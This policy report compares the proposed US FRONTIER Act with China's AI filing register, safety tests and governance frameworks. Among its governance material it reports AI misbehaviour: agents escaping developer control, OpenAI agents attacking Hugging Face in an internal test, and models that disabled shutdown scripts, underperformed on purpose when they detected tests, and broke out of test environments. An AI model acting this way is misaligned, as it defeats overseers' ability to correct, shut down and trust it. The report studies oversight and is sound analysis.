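The bill is much broader on incidents. Any unauthorised access to a model's weights would count, and so would any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had occurred. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 episodes. These would probably have qualified, although the bill does not define "loss of control". Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepted.

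The public would not see the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. From 2028 the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an anonymised annual account of the incidents. State attorneys general could ask for the incident reports themselves, so more officials could see them than under California's current law. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of $1 million per violation for each day it continued, while California's law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, however long it lasts.

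### Independent verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act would require two outside checks. A large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own plan. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were good enough. This judgement matters more than the audit, because the audit would not strengthen a weak plan.

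The verification organisation would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for internal models, and would work as follows:

1. At least every six months it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The organisation has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that is adequate.
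4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and a summary.

If a federal or participating state official thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary must review them. The full report would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

The organisation could not order the developer to do anything. The House text would penalise a developer for failing to hire the organisation, give it access or answer its report, but not for declining to follow its advice. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

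It would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. This is much more demanding than requiring a company to keep its own promises. But the bill provides no method for comparing, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. A developer confident that its model would bring enormous benefits could use this test to justify a considerable risk, and many of the people exposed to that risk might never share in the benefits.

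Fathom, a group that campaigns for this approach, praises the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers that can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. But the developer picks its verifier and presumably pays it, so a strict verifier could lose customers. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules. It would also require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

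The bill would also protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this protection, the main penalty for careless checking would be losing the licence, which depends on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke it.

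OpenAI said in September that it supported parts of the bill, its first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more guarded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### The power to stop a model

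The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state frontier law gives an official this power. An order served on 1 March could run like this:

| Date | Step | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A provisional order takes effect | The developer |
| By 4 March | The Secretary sends a copy to Congress | Four congressional committees |
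| By 11 March | The developer may ask for a hearing | The Secretary |
| By 10 April | The Secretary holds the hearing and rules on it | The developer |
| 12 April | A final order replaces the provisional one, which would have lapsed on 15 April | Anyone, with redactions |
| 11 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding | Anyone, if the Secretary renews it |

A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

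The bill requires publication only of final orders, so in this example the public might not hear of the provisional order for six weeks unless the developer or a member of Congress disclosed it. During those weeks, the developer could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appointed, would run the hearing on the Secretary's own decision. A court could later set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

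An official could misuse this power against a company that had displeased the President. The bill reduces that danger by requiring written reasons, early notice to Congress and a fresh finding every 90 days. But the word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A government lawyer could therefore argue that only the risk has to exist now, and that the disaster could be years away.

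The opposite danger is that the Secretary does nothing. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who would receive the incident reports and the verifiers' findings, but can overrule that official. This leaves part of the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society found in the current system. The bill also forbids every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model under other powers because of imminent catastrophic risk. If a future export-control directive like the one of 12 June were based mainly on such a risk, a developer could challenge it in court.

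### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Bonta's case against OpenAI relies on general consumer and nuisance law, so it could probably continue. California's training-data law, AB 2013, would have a better chance of surviving than under the June draft, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

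Public Knowledge, which objected to the June draft, now supports the FRONTIER Act because of this narrowing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the clause still reaches the laws that matter most for frontier models. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" might suggest that existing laws are safe, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the summary.

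The House text's preemption clause would also apply as soon as the bill became law, because the text sets no later start date. Developers would have a year to publish their first federal plans, and verification would start only after the government had licensed someone to do it. States could therefore lose the power to enforce their own plan and audit requirements well before the federal replacements began. Congress could solve this by delaying preemption until the federal duties applied.

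The restriction in the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no expiry date, so it would last until Congress changed it. It would cover fewer subjects than the June draft, which had a three-year limit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia criticised the three-year ban at a Washington conference on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

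### The drafts of November

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, perhaps as part of a combined package. By the end of November, the bill had not become law and Trahan was rewriting it. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new House, which Democrats will control.

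On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people more. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in Politico that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. As of 29 November she had not released the full text.

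Anthropic has sent lawmakers a bill of its own, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The government could block a model's release if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators examine the models regularly. As reported, the bill's blocking power applies to a model's release, while the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary halt training and internal use. That difference matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Companies rarely ask for a power that officials could use against them, though this one would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

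In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another bill, SAFE AI. Lau and colleagues also report that more than two dozen House members have formed a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Neither the outline nor the caucus places any duty on developers.

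### One national rule or stricter state laws

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December conference that companies need one standard for all 50 states. States may define AI products differently or impose conflicting duties, and he argued that the cost would hurt small businesses most. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Most of the sum is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption.

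This argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general, because the few companies that cross the computing threshold are not small businesses, and California's and New York's laws are similar.

A better reason for a national rule is that a catastrophe would affect more than one state, and federal agencies have expertise in weapons and cyber operations that states lack. Fiefia opposes broad preemption, but he too would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

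One argument for keeping state laws is that three states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has passed none. States can also try rules that Congress might later copy. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed and more moderate ones passed, and it suggests using the ones that passed as a guide for federal law. State attorneys general also offer some protection if a federal administration chooses not to enforce its own rules. The FRONTIER Act preserves part of that protection by letting them sue under federal law, but their case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

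Butler told the conference that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that courts could settle direct conflicts between state and federal law under the ordinary rules. Trahan's floor would partly achieve this, but someone would have to decide which law protects people more. That is simple if a state has the same rule with a shorter deadline, but harder if the state gives developers 48 hours to report only incidents that injure someone, while the federal law gives them 72 hours to report every loss of control. A developer would want to know which law to follow before an incident happened, and the industry could fairly complain that the floor had left it with several sets of rules and a new argument about which applied.

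## What must Chinese developers file with the state, and what can the public see?

China requires companies to file most public AI services with the state, through two main procedures. Algorithm filing covers software that selects, ranks or generates content for users. Generative AI filing covers the models behind chatbots, image generators and similar products, and officials examine these filings much more closely. Under both procedures, companies give the internet regulator, the CAC, a detailed technical account, and the CAC publishes a few lines of it. Neither procedure applies to a model that a company uses only in-house.

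### Algorithm filing

The CAC created this procedure in its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. These algorithms select posts for a feed, rank search results or assign deliveries to couriers. In January 2023 the CAC extended filing to "deep synthesis", its term for images, video and voices that software generates or alters.

Companies file online, and the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local businesses, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents to submit: a signed commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm security, a security self-assessment, and the text it proposes to make public. The deadline is ten working days after the service starts, so the rules allow a company to launch before filing. But *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the system as approval before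 market entry. In practice it often works that way, because some app stores now require a filing number before they list a product.

The CAC provides seven self-assessment templates for different kinds of algorithm. A company that recommends content must explain how it keeps that content varied, while one that dispatches workers must evaluate the algorithm's decisions. Generative AI providers must describe the security of their models and data. Companies have ten working days to report any change to the information they filed.

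### Which generative AI services must file

The second procedure is based on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures in English, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", roughly those that could influence what people think or move them to act together. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that the article requires both a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, the assessment has become a separate and more demanding filing for the model itself.

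None of the rules defines "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation". Pi and her colleagues found that officials apply these terms to every AI service open to the public, including services built abroad. The Measures set no computing threshold, so a small company's chatbot and a frontier model from Alibaba both have to go through the procedure.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and use it internally for a year without filing anything under the Measures. A large developer doing the same in California would have to send the state regular risk summaries.

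Apps that call a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter procedure called registration. The local CAC office handles it and mainly keeps a record, without a full review.

### How a company files a generative AI service

1. The company contacts the CAC office in its province.
2. It assesses its own model and data against a standard written by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It submits the results with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
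3. Provincial officials test the service and discuss the results with the company, which may have to make changes and try again.
4. The provincial office sends the application up to the CAC in Beijing for review.
5. If the CAC accepts it, the service gets a filing number and a place on the public list.
6. The company displays the model's name and number in the product or on its details page.

Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the third step, the rounds of meetings and tests with local officials, so a company that thinks an official has asked for too much may struggle to cite a rule limiting the request. Outsiders also cannot see how often applicants fail or what they changed to pass.

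### What the tests measure

TC260 published its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. A developer has to write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

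| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, damage to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
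| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can distribute the rest as it likes. The first group contains all the political tests, but it also covers harms that most governments try to limit, such as terrorist propaganda. Some entries are ambiguous, such as "false information," which could mean an invented earthquake or an accurate report that officials deny.

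The 2024 text sets several pass rates:

- **Training data:** people check at least 4,000 items, and 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass rate of 98 per cent. A developer must not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful.
- **Answers:** the model answers at least 1,000 of the test questions, and 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable.
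- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought not to answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set that it ought to answer.

The second set of refusal questions includes some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The chatbot has to give answers that are acceptable to the officials who review them.

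The 90 per cent rate applies to the answers as a whole. If only 20 of a developer's 2,000 questions were about trade secrets, a model could get all 20 wrong and lose about one percentage point. None of the 31 risks covers a model that escapes its developer's control. Chinese policy addresses that risk in other documents.

### What the regulator receives and what it publishes

The best evidence on the contents of a filing comes from the CAC's own instructions to companies. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, studied screenshots in the user manual for the algorithm register and found questions whose answers never appeared in public. Pi and colleagues later compared the published entries with a wider set of templates and rules. Their findings together give this picture:

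| Subject | What the regulator receives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm | Company name |
| Purpose | Name, type, use and purpose of the algorithm | The same, in brief, with a filing number |
| Workings | Model design and the logic of the algorithm | At most a short description in plain language |
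| Training data | Name and source of each dataset, and whether the algorithm's inputs include personal or biometric information | Nothing |
| Risks | Security self-assessment and preventive measures | Nothing |
| Product | How users reach each function, monthly active users, protections for children | Name of the product |
| Extra documents for generative AI | User agreement, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Nothing from the filing |

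Even the published description of an algorithm may be nearly useless. Sheehan and Du looked at the entry for "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social media platform Weibo. According to the entry, the algorithm adds together a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Most people could have guessed that much, and the entry leaves out how Weibo calculates the coefficient and whether staff can remove a topic by hand.

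Companies do not appear to give the CAC their code or direct access to their algorithms, and officials may find what they do receive hard to understand. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their technology at a meeting with the CAC. The meeting took place in the register's first year, and officials have handled thousands of filings since. But Pi and colleagues, writing in 2026, still could not establish how officials verify the technical documents or whether they have the capacity to do so.

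### The entry for Apple Intelligence

Apple's AI features for Chinese iPhones completed the generative AI procedure in 2026. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026), the public information consists of the service's name, the company (Apple Technology Development (Shanghai)), the completion date (8 July 2026), the type of device and the filing number (Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057).

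That number appears to contain a date, 16 June 2025. If the application entered the system that day, the review took more than a year. The entry omits the reason for the delay, what Apple changed in the meantime, the model's test results and the subjects the model refuses to discuss. In November Shanghai's regulator extended the registration to tablets and laptops, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

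The filing numbers do help people trace whose models they are using. Official records for the newer iPhones now list three filings, one for Apple Intelligence and two for the Alibaba models Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen) and Tongyi Wanxiang. A user can therefore find out that a Chinese company's model may be producing the phone's answers.

### How many services have filed

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes new totals about every two months. The latest, from its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), are 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications. The earlier figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*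 (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China added 449 filed services in the eight months to October, slightly more than in all of 2025. These are counts of services, which can differ from the number of models or companies because one company can file several services and many applications can use the same model.

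The separate algorithm register is larger. In November 2025 it had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and about 87 per cent of the entries concerned generative AI. Tencent had the most, with 33. DeepSeek had two, and the CAC published the first in June 2024, seven months before the company's reasoning model drew worldwide attention. A careful reader could have noticed the company early but would not have learned from the entry how capable its models were.

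Some of the growth in filings may reflect local industrial policy as well as legal compliance, since Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Since 1 September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes two kinds. A visible label, such as a watermark on a video, tells people that AI made the content. A hidden label in the file's metadata lets software identify the content.

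The rules also require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and mark the content for their users. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects other signs of AI generation, it must mark the content as suspected AI output. A user can ask an AI provider for a copy without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

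Labels appear on the content itself, so they give the public information that the filing register does not. A label can tell viewers that AI made a video, but not how the developer trained or tested the model. Hidden labels work only if they survive copying and different companies' software can read them. In Shanghai, more than 30 companies have tested whether they can recognise each other's labels.

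### Penalties and enforcement

The fines for failing to file are small. Under the 2022 rules, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000 at most). California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million. But Chinese officials can also suspend a service, which would cost a large company far more than either fine. Pi and colleagues add that managers could face criminal charges in extreme cases.

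App stores help enforce the rules. Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, one leading store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, telling developers that they lacked the licences required in China. Huawei has since added a check for filings and labels to its own app store.

The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns under the name Qinglang, or "clear and bright". The campaign that began in April 2026 targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and poisoned training data (data altered to corrupt a model). In its first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed more than 6 million pieces of content, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. They also opened a channel for public complaints. These totals show that the CAC is active, but they combine trivial and serious cases, so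 they are weak evidence of whether AI services became safer.

Police inspections in 2026 provide better evidence of whether services that have filed follow the rules. Officers examined services that had already filed or registered, and found problems with the source, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 per cent of the companies they inspected. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reported on 6 December that more than 200 services had not met a basic cybersecurity requirement. Some models would give an attacker personal information or internal passwords. The police concluded that filing was an entry procedure and "not proof of safety". Their notice described one offender as a leading model developer but did not name it.

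### Does a mandatory register make China's system more transparent?

China's compulsory register lets the CAC find out, before a chatbot reaches the public, where its training data came from, which words it blocks and how it performed on a prescribed set of tests. California receives no equivalent file on public models under SB 53. It does receive risk summaries for models in internal use, whereas the CAC's filing rules require nothing for them.

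The public usually learns more about a frontier model in California than in China. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments and training data, while China's register gives a name, a company, a number and a date. The register is also hard to search, because the CAC releases the algorithm entries in batches of Word documents that readers must download and combine.

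The Chinese register does cover many more companies. It lists more than a thousand services, and anyone can check whether a particular one has filed, while SB 53 produces no public list of the developers it covers. Pi and colleagues also found that entries with little detail can, taken together, give a useful picture of an industry. In the algorithm register, 76 per cent of organisations had filed only one algorithm, while a few large companies had filed many.

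The comparison with Britain helps show that mandatory filing makes Chinese companies more transparent to the state but not to the public. Britain's register is also mandatory, but it covers algorithms that public bodies use, mainly in central government, and it publishes details of their data, risks and design in a searchable database. However, nobody reviews the entries, and departments face no consequences for neglecting them. Two police forces published a record of a tool for assessing domestic abuse, which listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool came into use. By 2025 they had not added the assessment, and only other sources revealed that they had put the project on hold. British readers therefore get more information than Chinese readers but can't be sure it is current, while Chinese officials review what companies file and keep most of it from the public.

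### Is the register mainly a tool of censorship?

Much of the design supports this view. The duty to file depends on a service's influence over public opinion, and the CAC, which runs the register, also controls online speech. The Interim Measures require providers to uphold core socialist values. Developers must submit their lists of blocked keywords, and TC260 requires at least 50 questions for each risk in the first group, compared with 20 for each commercial or privacy risk. The advocacy group Human Rights in China argues in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that the authorities increasingly build political requirements into AI systems themselves. The refusal tests support this, since they affect both what a chatbot will say about politics and what it will refuse to say.

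IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports that the police found a similar emphasis among companies. Most operators still put their protective resources into making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data, according to the police, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Companies presumably concentrated on what they expected officials to punish.

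But 23 of the 31 risks are outside the first group, and they include leaked personal information, discrimination and bad medical advice. TC260 requires as many questions for each type of discrimination as for each risk in the first group. The topics in algorithm filings also include the treatment of delivery workers and the protection of children, which a government interested only in censorship would have little reason to ask about. The police inspections covered fraud and insecure software as well as harmful content.

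Censorship is probably the register's most important single purpose, but it is hard to prove that the register exists mainly for censorship. Outsiders would need to know how many applications the CAC rejected over political answers, and how many over privacy or unsafe advice. The CAC publishes the services that passed but gives no reasons for rejecting the others.

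## How does China oversee the most severe risks from advanced AI?

Chinese officials address the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted weapons and models escaping their developers' control mainly through guidance that carries no penalties. They have added a few binding rules since 2025 and announced more. But China's filing procedure does not test whether a model could escape its developer's control. And as of early December 2026, no Chinese rule appeared to require developers to send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk. California requires such assessments for models that developers use internally.

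### Three versions of the safety framework

The main guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that wrote the filing tests, has published a new version every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks. The entry describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The framework matches each risk to technical remedies, but for this one it offers only emergency controls on AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Such controls might let a power company shut down a faulty system, but they would not stop a model from escaping its developer's computers.

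Several of the 2024 recommendations bear on severe risks:

- Developers should test their models regularly and write detailed reports that propose improvements.
- They should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data.
- They should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version.
- Companies that offer AI services should publicise what their products can and cannot do, and report safety incidents promptly to the authorities.

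TC260 did not specify who should read the test reports. It wanted the state to register AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but gave no figure for that level.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it added the possibility that AI could make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence and then begin to gather resources and power. TC260 also made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles, but gave developers no way to show that they had met this goal.

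TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, cites industry reports of models that had already disabled a shutdown script and kept working, and of others that had deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. Some models had also broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. This closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though TC260 names no company. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls the validity of safety tests into question, which is a problem for any regulator that relies on a developer's test report. The preface also warns that AI systems that improve themselves may develop faster than humans can predict or control.

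TC260 also criticises closed models because their developers alone design the safeguards, which outsiders then struggle to audit. Most leading American models are closed. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which TC260 criticises because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy.

The new version has a long appendix on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It says companies should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve high-risk operations, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026). When they retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and stop any remaining processes. Companies, research institutes and the CAC's technical centre helped write the document, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

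None of the framework's three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators can still use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Developers therefore have some reason to follow it, but it gives officials no power to fine those that do not.

### What companies must report and review

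China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains one article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI while improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. Regulators can cite it when they write more detailed rules, but it does not specify what developers must test or disclose.

The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, issued in September 2025, give most network operators four hours to tell the provincial CAC office about an incident that officials would class as "relatively major" or worse, according to Mondaq. The deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies to network security in general, so a company whose model had deceived its testers without damaging a network might not have to report it.

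TC260 published a separate emergency guide for generative AI in the same month. It advises providers to immediately report certain serious incidents to the authorities, such as those that affect more than 10,000 users. Mondaq cites grave violations of "core socialist values" and large data leaks as examples.

Ethics review can reach research before a company has a product. In April 2026, ten government departments issued a trial guideline under which reviewers consider a project's controllability, fairness and effect on human well-being (People's Daily Online's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026)). Under the 2025 draft, work on highly autonomous decision-making systems needed a second review by experts. If officials apply this requirement widely, outsiders could assess projects at a stage of development that the filing procedure misses. Its effect will depend on how independent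 the reviewers are and whether they count a general-purpose frontier model as a decision-making system.

### Rules for AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. Under the policy, developers should improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It also provides that users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

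Lawyers differ slightly on how to classify the policy. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, lists it among China's laws and regulations, while Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026) calls it a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. The second description seems more accurate, since an instruction to "improve" an ability sets no minimum standard for companies to meet.

A mandatory national standard on agent safety, which officials have begun drafting, could set that minimum. Most Chinese technical standards are recommendations, but companies must comply with mandatory ones. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI, said the agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Its effect will depend largely on whether the drafters require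 independent laboratories to test compliance or let developers certify themselves. Chinese standards already allow developers to commission outside assessments, but officials have not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

### The benchmark and the life-cycle standards

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is building its own safety benchmark. Chen reported in July that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help (*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). The benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human review and cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

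The ministry's benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's filing tests. If the ministry is using TC260's list, the benchmark will measure chatbots more consistently but add little testing for loss of control. A model could then score well and still be dangerous because of risks outside the list.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced a broader plan for safety standards covering AI systems from development to operation, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese news report. Wang said developers and operators would have to be open about safety risks, incidents and security flaws. If the final rules required them to publish this information, the Chinese public could learn about incidents that American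 developers may report in confidence. But Wang might have meant disclosure to regulators or business customers. He also promised transition periods and trial schemes in which companies could make mistakes, and gave no date for the rules in the remarks Báo Mới reported.

### The export controls of October 2026

China's first numerical thresholds for frontier models came from trade policy. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export or cannot export at all. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and ensure that "AI remains under human control" (KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026)).

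A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that met any one of three tests, as ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains:

1. its training used at least 10^26 computing operations;
2. it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training;
3. it ranks in the world's top ten in evaluations by major testing organisations or industry platforms.

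Core technology includes a model's weights, its source code, its design, saved copies from training and methods for training it efficiently.

The first test uses the same threshold as California's law. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computation, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had reached the second test's threshold of 2 trillion parameters. The parameter count is a more suitable test for Chinese developers because many of them are short of chips and build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task. But a company could avoid this test by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

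The ranking test is the vaguest. The ministries do not name a ranking body, and a developer could need a licence because its model ranked in the global top ten for specialised skills, worldwide usage, training efficiency or even safety.

The draft would also restrict model exports based on training data. Companies could not export models trained on what China calls "core data", and would need a licence to export many trained on "important data", a broader category of information that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, notes that these restrictions could apply even if the data never left China.

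How a developer takes its model abroad matters as much as the model's size. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes several exemptions:

| What the developer does with a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use it through an app or online service | No export control |
| Runs it on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
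| Releases it as open source | No control on what is already public; streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports |
| Licenses the weights privately to a foreign company | Needs an export licence |

These exemptions make it hard to see the controls as mainly a safety measure, because a foreign attacker could use a powerful model through an app as easily as a legitimate customer. ChinaTalk classifies the frontier-model controls as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Other entries have a clearer security purpose, including a ban on exporting AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

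### What the state learns from export registration

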